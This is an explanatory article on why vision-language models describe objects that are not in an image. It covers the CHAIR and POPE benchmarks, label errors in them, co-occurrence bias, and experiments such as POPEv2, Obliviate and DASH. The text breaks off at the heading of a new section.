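# Why large vision-language models describe things that are not in the image

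## What is a visual hallucination, and how is one measured?

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its answers sometimes contain visual hallucinations, which are statements about the image that the image does not support, such as mentions of things it does not contain. The problem is older than LVLMs. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. Neural Baby Talk, a captioning program, described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. Another program, TopDown, produced the less detailed but accurate caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone".

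CIDEr, the standard quality score of the day, compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same image. The caption with the bench scored 0.87, and the accurate caption scored 0.54. The error is plausible, since people do sit on benches to make calls. Invented objects tend to suit the scene in this way. Explaining them means finding out where, in building and running a model, a plausible guess can replace something seen.

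### How an LVLM turns an image into words

An LVLM has a vision encoder, a language model and a network that connects the two. LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that appears in much of the research on hallucination, is a simple example. Its vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about what the patch shows. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it learned only from text and works with vectors of a different size. A connecting layer (a single matrix in the first LLaVA) therefore converts them into "image tokens", which have the same format as the vectors for words. The image tokens go before the user's request, and the language model processes the whole sequence as if it were text.

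The answer then comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If $v$ stands for the image tokens, $x$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the sequence. The formula allows $v$ to have little influence on this choice. The degree to which the output depends on $v$ is called its grounding. The expectation that comes from the text alone is called the language prior. For example, the text "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a" makes "bench" or "chair" likely, whatever the image shows. Once the model adds "bench" to the sequence, every later token is conditioned on it.

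### Where the suspected causes could enter

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in training: separate pretraining of the two large components, alignment on image-caption pairs, and instruction tuning.

Pretraining could introduce two of the suspected causes of hallucination. Developers usually train the vision encoder to place matching images and text close together in a shared space and mismatched pairs far apart. If that task never required the encoder to tell two similar scenes apart, the difference may be faint or missing in its vectors, which leaves the language model with poor information about the image. The language model, meanwhile, learns from text which things usually occur together. In *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a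 green tomato, where the encoder picks up the green but the language model has learned mostly from text about red tomatoes. They also point out that the language model is often much more capable than the encoder, and that the combined system may rely on it too heavily.

The alignment stage trains a model to reproduce image captions, treating them as correct descriptions. LLaVA used 595,000 image-caption pairs in this stage and trained only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model. A caption that names an absent object trains the model to name it too. If a caption covers only a small part of the image, the model gets little training in connecting the rest with words.

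Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of an image, a request and an answer, is the training stage most suspected of causing hallucinations. For LLaVA, GPT-4 worked from text alone to expand short human captions into about 158,000 conversation-style examples. LLaVA was then trained to imitate any details GPT-4 had made up as if they were correct. Most instruction sets of that period also drew on Microsoft's COCO photograph collection, so they covered a narrow range of objects. Long training answers may require more detail than the vision encoder can supply, and too many questions with the answer "yes" may teach the model a yes-bias, a tendency to say yes more often than the evidence warrants.

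Many later models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. If it rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, the model will learn to guess. Training also can't repair a weakness in a component that stays frozen. LLaVA's vision encoder was frozen during both alignment and instruction tuning, while Shu and colleagues describe a final stage that updates the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model together.

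### Objects, attributes and relations

Most researchers classify hallucinations by what the text gets wrong. Suppose the image shows a green apple on a table. A description that adds a knife contains an object hallucination. Calling the apple red is an attribute hallucination, and saying that it floats in the air is a relation hallucination. Shu and colleagues, who prefer the word "misalignment", say an object error occurs when $O' \not\subseteq O$, where $O$ is the set of objects in the image and $O'$ is the set in the description. By this definition, leaving out the apple is not a hallucination, although their survey lists failure to recognize the apple among its object errors.

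*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which the image contradicts, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be checked against the image. For example, a caption that says there is a wallet in a man's closed bag is extrinsic. Both kinds count as visual hallucinations here because the image supports neither, but the automatic measures have no separate category for objects that might be present but out of view.

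Other schemes sort errors by their origin. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates perception hallucinations, where the model misreads the image, from reasoning hallucinations, where it draws a wrong inference from what it read. This division is useful for choosing a repair, but it is an awkward starting point for studying causes, because one must decide an error's cause before categorizing it.

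### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to catch what CIDEr had missed. It has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

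The bench caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is not in the image, so CHAIR_I is 1/3, or 33%, and CHAIR_S for this caption is 100%. TopDown's caption mentions a person and a cell phone, which are both in the image, so its CHAIR_I and CHAIR_S are zero. For a test set of just these two captions, CHAIR_I would be 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIR_S would be 1/2, or 50%.

CHAIR checks captions only for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. A program splits each caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to labels, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a special case so that it doesn't count as a dog. To determine which objects are in the image, Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object labels with its human captions, because each source has gaps. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which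 people also call tables, and the caption writers left out many objects. Using either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high.

By this measure, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the 2018 programs contained an invented object. LVLMs did not start out better. Li and colleagues tested five of them in 2023 and found that 32.7% of LLaVA's short captions contained one, against 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model. They also found that the score depended heavily on the request. They asked for captions in two ways, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image", and got these results:

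| Model | CHAIR_I, "short caption" | Average length | CHAIR_I, "brief description" | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 64.3 | 18.8% | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 11.6 | 18.2% | 45.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 35.8 | 30.2% | 98.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 24.7 | 9.2% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 8.5 | 2.5% | 7.5 |

Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym moves LLaVA from slightly better than MultiModal-GPT to slightly worse. Caption length is part of the reason. CHAIR_S rises almost automatically as captions grow, because each extra object mentioned could be wrong, and for LLaVA it went from 32.7% to 62.7%. CHAIR_I is a share of the objects mentioned, so length alone should not change it. If it rises, a larger share of the objects in the longer captions must be wrong. But length should not be given too much weight, because MiniGPT-4's captions became almost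 five times as long while its CHAIR_I rose by only 2.5 points.

Researchers now tend to fix the test conditions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, follows a common protocol in which models are always prompted for a detailed description and can generate up to 512 new tokens. This makes models comparable within a study, but a CHAIR score from one protocol is still a poor guide to a score from another.

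CHAIR's fixed vocabulary is harder to work around. CHAIR doesn't penalize a model for inventing a violin, because COCO has no label for violins. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an alternative, ALOHa, in which a language model extracts the objects from a caption and compares them by meaning with reference objects, which need not come from a fixed list. CHAIR also ignores attributes and relations, and it favors cautious captions, because one that names only a single obvious object gets a perfect score of zero.

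### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid having to analyze captions and control for their length. POPE instead checks a model's answers to questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe the most common version. It uses 500 COCO images with at least three labeled objects each, and asks six questions about every image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent ones come from one of three procedures:

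- Random: any three objects from the list that the image lacks.
- Popular: the three objects most frequent in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For a photograph of a table laid without forks, the random version of POPE might ask about a giraffe, the popular version about a car and the adversarial version about a fork. Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no", and the "yes" questions are the same in all three. If a model wrongly answers "yes" more often in the popular or adversarial version than in the random one, the choice of absent objects explains the difference. POPE therefore tests whether models tend to invent objects that are common or that often appear alongside those in the image.

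The usual summary score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yeses that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can make a model look partly competent even if it ignores the image. A model that answers yes to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Accuracy, at 50%, is less misleading, and so is the share of yes answers, which was close to 100% for some early LVLMs.

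POPE also inherits COCO's labeling mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-label all 500 images by consensus. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, parsley on a plate was labeled "broccoli", and a scooter was labeled "motorcycle". COCO's labels were also inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, mostly because the original annotators had missed something small, such as a person behind glass.

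This imbalance favors models that tend to answer yes, since a wrong "yes" label makes a false yes count as correct. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered yes to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth on average F1. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, with a yes rate of 44%, rose from twelfth to second. In the random version, the number of false yes answers almost doubled for most models.

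As models improve, label errors make up a growing share of the mistakes that a test records. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding where in an image a model should look, reports on 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. The corrected labels made 137 of them right and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors, less than a quarter of the original number. A gap of a point or two between recent models on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them. Correcting the labels also does not make the test harder, and many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly.

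Some newer work tries to mark the exact hallucinated words in an answer, which would cover attributes and relations as well as objects. This marking is difficult to automate. Jin and colleagues trained models specifically for the task and reported the best results so far on an existing benchmark, with an average F1 of 57.6 when a marked passage had to overlap substantially with the actual hallucination to count as correct.

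### What counts as evidence for a cause

CHAIR and POPE count errors. To say why they happen, researchers need comparisons, and four sorts are common.

The easiest evidence to gather is a correlation with the training data. Li and colleagues, for instance, checked whether the objects that LVLMs invent are also frequent in COCO. A match is suggestive, but objects that are common in COCO are also common in ordinary text and in everyday settings such as kitchens, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the tendency came from the instruction data or from the language model's pretraining.

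Researchers can get closer to a cause by changing one thing in the training and measuring again. Rohrbach and colleagues changed the training objective. When they trained TopDown to imitate human captions, 8.4% of its captions contained an invented object, and when they trained it with a reward for a high CIDEr score, 13.6% did. Of the five programs they trained both ways, three got worse, one stayed the same and one improved slightly. They also changed the data, so that the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose to 11.3%, but the test images changed too, which may explain some of the increase. Many retraining studies of LVLMs have the same problem, because a new set of captions usually differs from the old one in length and style as well as in the property under study.

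Researchers can also change the input without changing the model. Li and colleagues did this with their two requests, using the same weights and images and varying only the wording. A more drastic change is to remove the image. In *CueClash* (2026), a test of how models judge three-dimensional relations in images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.7% of 600 questions correctly with the image and 50.3% from the text alone, so the image clearly contributed. Experiments like these show what a finished model depends on, but not which part of its training caused that dependence.

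Finally, researchers can examine the vectors inside a model. A typical method is to train a small classifier, or probe, to tell from these vectors whether an object is present. Rohrbach and colleagues used an early version of this method. They trained one predictor on the same visual features that the captioning programs used and another on caption text alone, then checked which would have made the program's mistake. For a plate of food that a program had described as "broccoli and a fork", the visual predictor suggested bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text predictor ranked fork first. Programs that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that matched the text predictor's. The weakness of probes is that information can be present in a model without affecting its output. To show that it has an effect, researchers have to alter the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

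### How often leading models hallucinate in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions, about a thousand of them on objects, attributes and relations. These are the shares of answers that it counted as hallucinations:

| Model | Existence of objects | Attributes | Relations |
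|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 23.0% | 46.4% | 34.5% |

The leading models do worst on relations, which POPE and CHAIR do not measure. Oddly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, invented objects less often than any of the GPT or Gemini models, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as badly on object existence as a much older LLaVA model.

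Some of this is probably an artifact. The rates come from an automatic rule that checks for known wrong answers, and its results matched human judgments in 74% of cases. The rule also penalizes long answers. When Zhou and colleagues broke the answers into single claims and checked each one, Gemini no longer looked much more prone to fabrication than GPT. The questions come largely from existing hallucination tests, and annotators edited some of the images to make them harder, so 14% can't be taken as the error rate for ordinary photographs. However, GPT-5.2's overall rate rose from about 28% to 34% when the researchers added distractions to the images and prompts.

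These models are no longer the newest, and fewer figures have been published for their successors. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images, not whether it describes them correctly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. In June 2026, a journalist concluded in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* that the two companies were level and that neither was "all that good".

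*CueClash*, from November 2026, includes a recent leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, which got 14.3% of the questions about spatial relations wrong. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 20.7% wrong. When the prompt also stated the thresholds for the relations, Opus 5.5's error rate fell to 6.8%, so about half of its apparent mistakes may have been disagreements over when a relation such as "in front of" applies.

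## Do models invent the objects their training data showed most often?

One suspected cause of visual hallucinations is narrow training data. If most training images show the same few kinds of object in the same few combinations, a model may learn to mention those objects whether or not they are in the image. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Early LVLMs mostly invented common objects in their captions, and they were more likely to say that an absent object was present if it fit the scene. But models also correctly mention common objects more often than rare ones, and when researchers ask about particular objects, models can make more errors about rare ones.

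### Narrow images and narrow instructions

Many instruction sets reuse images from COCO, so their images have little variety. A few of COCO's 80 labeled object types, such as people, chairs and dining tables, appear far more often than the rest, and some objects tend to appear together, like a laptop, a mouse and a keyboard. Li and colleagues, who developed the POPE benchmark, proposed that large vision-language models learn both patterns from their instruction data. The models would then invent objects that are frequent overall and objects that often accompany the ones actually in the image.

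Instructions can be narrow too. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned *MiniGPT-4* for 400 steps, about seven minutes on one GPU, using about 3,500 image descriptions, each paired with some version of the request "Describe this image in detail". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model learned from just four instruction templates, all for captioning. *InstructBLIP* (2023) covers more tasks but also relies on short lists of templates, which include "Briefly describe the content of the image."

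Liu and colleagues suggested that this lack of variety explains why models follow instructions poorly, for example by writing a long description when the user wanted something else. It might also cause hallucinations, since a model trained only to describe things has not been trained to say that something is missing. But the early models do not fit this idea well. By Liu and colleagues' count, MiniGPT-4's instruction data covered one task and LLaVA's covered three, yet MiniGPT-4 invented fewer objects in its captions. InstructBLIP, with its many templates, invented the fewest. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether variety reduces hallucinations. Liu and colleagues' dataset, LRV-Instruction, cannot show this either, because it added variety and questions about absent things at the same time.

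### How a common pairing can outweigh the image

Suppose that 80% of the dining tables in the training images have a chair beside them. For a new image of a dining table, the odds of a chair are then 4 to 1 before one looks for it. Bayes' rule gives the odds after looking:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{chair})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no chair})}$$

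If the visual evidence is unclear but half as likely to arise with a chair as without one, the odds of a chair fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. A model that followed this rule would still mention a chair, even though the image evidence counted against there being one.

A model can reasonably rely on how often objects appeared together in its training images, as long as those images are representative. Suppose 80% of all dining tables have chairs, and the evidence in a particular image halves the odds of a chair. The correct probability is then 67%, and a model that mentions a chair will be right two times out of three. But if only 40% of the tables that users photograph have chairs, the same evidence lowers the odds from 2:3 to 1:3, a probability of 25%, so the model should leave the chair out.

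Weak vision matters as well, because clear visual evidence would outweigh the skewed training data. If the evidence were a hundred times less likely with a chair than without one, the odds of a chair would fall from 4 to 0.04, a probability of about 4%. LVLMs do not do this calculation explicitly, but their training pushes them toward similar results. When the image vectors leave it unclear whether there is a chair, a model predicts training captions best by following the frequencies in the data.

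### Which objects did early LVLMs invent?

To test their proposals, Li and colleagues examined captions of COCO images from four LVLMs. For each image, they calculated what share of the invented objects were among the $k$ most frequent in COCO, and then averaged these shares to get a "hit ratio":

$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $\text{Hallucinated}(i)$ is the number of invented objects in the caption of image $i$, and $\text{Hit}@k(i)$ is how many of those are in the top $k$. If a caption invents a chair and a toaster, and only the chair is in the top ten, the share for that image is 1/2. A second ratio, $\text{HR}_C@k$, covers images that contain a particular object, such as a dining table, and counts the $k$ objects that most often accompany it. These are the results for $k = 10$:

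| Model | Ten commonest objects | Ten commonest companions of a dining table | Ten commonest companions of a chair | Ten commonest companions of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 66% | 59% | 76% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 56% | 52% | 69% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 56% | 57% | 64% |

About half of the invented objects were among the ten most common, and more than half of those invented in dining-table scenes were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table. If the models had invented each of COCO's 80 objects equally often, any ten would have accounted for 12.5%. The link with frequency is weaker among less common objects. Objects ranked 31st to 40th in frequency made up 3% of those LLaVA invented, while those ranked 51st to 60th made up almost 9%.

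The comparison with 12.5% makes the effect look larger than it is, because models also mention common objects more often when they are right. If captions mentioned 1,000 objects, 500 from the ten most common kinds and 500 from the other seventy, and 10% of the mentions in each group were wrong, half of the invented objects would come from the ten most common kinds, much as in the table. Yet the model would be no more likely to be wrong when it mentioned a chair than when it mentioned a toaster. Li and colleagues did not report how often the models mentioned each object, so the hit ratios are not enough to rule this out.

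MiniGPT-4's result also casts doubt on COCO-based instruction data as the source of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images from Conceptual Captions and kept its language model frozen, so it did not learn COCO's object frequencies from its instructions. Its hit ratio for common objects was still the same as LLaVA's. MiniGPT-4 may have been exposed to COCO through its vision components, which came from an earlier model, BLIP-2. A simpler explanation is that the preference came from other training data, since COCO's common objects are common almost everywhere.

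POPE gets around the problem of how often models mention things, because the researchers choose the objects. The accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues published imply these rates of wrong "yes" answers when the absent objects were random, common (popular) or typical of the scene (adversarial):

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |

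Two models were more likely to say yes to an absent object if it was common, and more likely still if it suited the scene. The other three answered yes to almost everything, so their answers could vary little with the type of object. Neuhaus and Hein found labeling mistakes in POPE's "no" answers, but too few to explain such large increases. These increases are better evidence than the hit ratios that frequency and co-occurrence matter, although they do not show which stage of training is responsible.

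Newer models make far fewer of these errors on COCO's objects. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (*DASH*, 2025) report that PaliGemma, a small model from Google, answered yes to only 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent, or 3%. When they checked those images, they found that 35 contained the object and 31 were ambiguous.

Newer models can still answer many questions correctly from expectations alone. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) describes a test in which noise replaced the images. Models still averaged more than 95% on questions about ordinary scenes, but did much worse on counterintuitive ones. The paper attributes the high score to co-occurrence. The models may instead assume by default that a scene is normal, which would give the right answers for ordinary scenes without any knowledge of which particular things tend to appear together.

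### Objects that the caption has already mentioned

An invented object may fit the words already in the caption as well as the image. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, Datta and Sundararaman (2025) checked whether each invented object was the one that appeared most often in the training data alongside something mentioned earlier in the caption. This was true of 20% of the objects LLaVA invented and 16% of those mPLUG-Owl invented. If a caption had already mentioned four objects, a random pick from COCO's 80 object types would match at most 5% of the time. But many COCO objects probably appear most often with a person, so these figures may partly reflect how common an object is overall.

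Datta and Sundararaman also introduced CAOS (Context-Aware Object Similarities), a set of scores that measure how similar an invented object is to other objects. The scores compare word embeddings, which are vectors that place related words close together. In all five models they tested, invented objects were more similar to the three most common objects in COCO (0.47 to 0.52 on average) than to the objects in the image (0.30 to 0.40).

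This comparison is somewhat lopsided because an invented object can exactly match one on the list of common objects, for a similarity of 1, but can never exactly match an object in the image. Comparing models on the same measure avoids this problem. MiniGPT-4, which had no COCO images in its instruction data, scored 0.47 for similarity to the most common COCO objects, against 0.50 for LLaVA and 0.51 for mPLUG-Owl. We would expect this if COCO-based instructions strengthened the preference for common objects, but the gap is small.

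### Changing which objects appear together

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) proposes that models learn a co-occurrence bias during training that leads them to misjudge what is in an image. One way to test this is to change which objects appear together in the training data and train again. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) did this in *Let there be a clock on the beach* with UpDown and AoA, two captioning models that predate LVLMs. They swapped objects in COCO's training captions, so "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog". Their most effective method kept a running count of object pairs and favored rare ones, which gradually evened out the frequencies.

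The altered captions no longer matched the photographs. The researchers therefore also gave the programs a list of the objects in each image and made the same swaps in the list. This means that there are two changes to separate. These are the shares of captions with an invented object:

| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Image and object list | 6.4% | 7.1% |
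| Image, object list and changed pairings | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which directly names the objects in the image. Biten and colleagues also changed the pairings and deleted adjectives to avoid phrases such as "cute little broccoli", but together these changes removed only another 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. When they changed UpDown's pairings without deleting adjectives, the rate was 6.5%, no better than with the list alone.

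They then tested which input the programs relied on. With the object list blanked out, UpDown did slightly worse if it had trained on changed pairings (9.8% against 9.2%, where lower is better). With the image blanked out instead, it did much better (20.2% against 35.8%). The captions and lists had changed together during training while the photographs stayed the same, so UpDown had learned to rely on the list more than the image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether balanced pairings would help a model that has no such list. HalluciDoctor, a later project, rebalanced the pairings in LVLM instruction data, but it also corrected errors in that data.

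About 24% of the test images contained a pair of objects that COCO rarely shows together. The unmodified models invented an object in their captions about two percentage points more often on these images. This offers some support for the original idea, because models that had learned which objects usually appear together would make more mistakes on unusual scenes. But unusual scenes may also be harder to recognize for other reasons.

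### Hiding objects in familiar images

Several of POPE's developers later tried altering the images instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, built a test called POPEv2 from 500 COCO training images, which many LVLMs have trained on. They covered one object in each image with a black rectangle and asked whether that object was there. They asked the same question about the original image. These are the shares of correct answers for some of the models:

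| Model | Object visible (correct answer: yes) | Object covered (correct answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B reported the covered object about half the time. Models with a larger language model did not reliably do better, and the smallest Qwen2-VL model did best.

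A preference for common objects is unlikely to explain these errors. When an image had several suitable objects, the researchers put a black rectangle over the one that was least frequent in their collection so far. The rest of the scene still suggested the missing object, so co-occurrence is a better explanation. But the rectangle makes the errors harder to interpret, because it hides an object without showing that the place is empty. A person who saw a leash leading to a black rectangle might also guess that there was a dog behind it.

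*DO-Bench* (2026) has a more controlled design. Each scene lacks an object that would be typical there and contains another that is out of place. The test strengthens the context and the visual evidence separately. If the errors come from relying on what is typical of a scene, a stronger context should make models more likely to report the missing object and to deny that the unusual one is present.

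Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether LVLMs hallucinate more on images from their training data. They repeated the procedure with images from COCO's validation set, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen, and its F1 score was higher. This result is the main basis for their claim that LVLMs do hallucinate more on training images. If the claim holds, LLaVA-1.5 had memorized something about particular images as well as general patterns. But they made the comparison only with LLaVA-1.5, and F1 combines errors about covered objects with errors about visible ones.

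In another experiment, LLaVA-1.5 wrote new captions for images from its own training data. The training captions contained almost no invented objects by the CHAIR measure, but the new ones contained many. The model was therefore not just repeating errors it had learned for those images.

### Does the bias sit in the output layer?

The last step in an LVLM is the output layer, a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that most of the bias is in this layer. They trained probes on the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B to detect whether an image contained a dog, and tested them on 177 images in which a black rectangle covered the dog. Deep in the language model, a probe on the image tokens was right for 94.9% of the images, while the model's answers were right for 80.8%. The internal vectors seemed to contain the information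 that no dog was visible, but the model did not always use it.

These results come from one model and one kind of object. The test also had no images with a visible dog, so a probe slightly biased toward "no" would have scored well even if it was no better than the model at telling whether a dog was visible.

The researchers then developed Obliviate, a method that retrains only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the model's parameters. The model first writes captions for images from its training data, and a program picks out the phrases that contain invented objects. Training then minimizes

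$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{AR} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{DB}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{AR}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct text a low probability, $\mathcal{L}_{DB}$ is the log-probability of the invented phrases, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method suppresses them.

After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 84.2% of questions about covered objects correctly, up from 49.0%. Part of the gain came from the model answering "no" more often in general. The published scores imply that its accuracy on visible objects fell from 95% to about 82%. Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to about 83%. On a separate test of the model's captions, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 25.1% to 18.3%.

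LLaVA-NeXT-7B had an F1 score of 81.9 on POPEv2 before retraining. Retraining the output layer raised the score to 83.4, while retraining the whole model lowered it to 80.4. LoRA, which trains small additions throughout a model, lowered it to 77.6.

The output layer is a good place to correct the bias, but the bias may have started earlier, since a change at the last step can offset an earlier error. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the broader methods did worse because they disrupted how the model generates text, which would be a problem wherever the bias started. They also found that when an image showed a remote control, the output layer gave absent objects such as "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than less related ones. But the output layer calculates those scores from a vector that earlier layers produced, and that vector may already have been biased toward "TV".

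### Rare objects can be worse

COCO's 80 categories cannot reveal much about objects that models have rarely seen. DASH, the method that Augustin and colleagues developed, searches for errors on 380 kinds of object in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. A variant of the method turns these into artificial images and adjusts them until the LVLM tends to say yes while an object detector finds nothing.
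2. DASH retrieves real images that resemble the descriptions or artificial images. It keeps those in which the LVLM reports the object and the detector does not.
3. It looks for more images like the ones it kept, to check that the error is systematic.
4. It groups the misleading images into clusters.

DASH searched for images that make a model report an absent object. It found more than 950,000, in about 19,000 clusters, for PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. When the researchers checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's images by hand, the object was actually present in 5.2%, and 7.8% were ambiguous.

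Some clusters reflect familiar pairings. PaliGemma, for instance, reported a fireboat in pictures of police using water cannons. Other errors may occur because a word has more than one use. PaliGemma also reported a ptarmigan in pictures of mountains, perhaps because several mountains and ridges are named after the bird. LLaVA-NeXT reported a beehive in portraits of women, possibly because "beehive" is also a hairstyle.

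Augustin and colleagues then compared four groups of 25 objects, ranging from the most to the least common in OpenImages, a large collection of labeled photographs. The rarest objects produced the most false detections, averaging 506 misleading images each, and the number fell as objects became more common. PaliGemma had trained on questions about objects in OpenImages, so for that model the comparison is close to a direct test of training frequency. The LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend, although they had not trained on it.

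A simple preference for common objects would predict the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. When a model writes a caption, it chooses which objects to mention, and it will rarely bring up a ptarmigan. When a user asks about a ptarmigan, the model has to judge whether the image shows one. If its training included few pictures of the bird, the model may have learned little more about it than an association with mountains. Similarly, *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that text-only models are more likely to make things up about a concept if it was rare in their training data.

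It is hard to say how much worse models do on rare objects, because DASH counts the misleading images it finds rather than the share of questions a model gets wrong. A search for scenes that suggest a car will return many images of real cars, which the detector will discard. That leaves fewer chances to record an error than a search for a rare object such as a ptarmigan. The detector may also miss rare objects more often, which would inflate their error counts.

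The choice of language model also affects how often a model reports absent objects. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT had the same vision encoder and training procedure but different language models. When asked about an absent object in one set of images that misled PaliGemma, the Vicuna version wrongly said yes for 49% of the images, the Mistral version for 31% and the Llama version for 26%. Image data alone therefore cannot explain the errors. Some of the gap reflects a general tendency to say yes, since the Vicuna version also said yes more often when the object was present (87% of the time, against 81% for the Llama version).

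DASH-B is a harder test, built from 1,341 hand-checked images that had misled other models. LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered no to 60% of the questions about these images, compared with 96% on POPE. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 77% correctly. These error rates are not typical, because the images were selected to be misleading. But they show that a model can do very well on COCO's objects and still make systematic errors with other objects.

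Augustin and colleagues tested whether better coverage in the training data would reduce these errors. For each object, they fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 misleading images that did not contain it and 400 images that did. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, and none of the test images were in the training set. The model improved on both present and absent objects, so it had not just become more inclined to say no. This is stronger evidence for a role of training data than the frequency correlations, because they changed the data and the errors fell. Accuracy also rose from 93.2% to 95.4% on the object questions in AMBER, another hallucination test, but fell slightly on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%.

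## Do errors in machine-written captions pass into the model?

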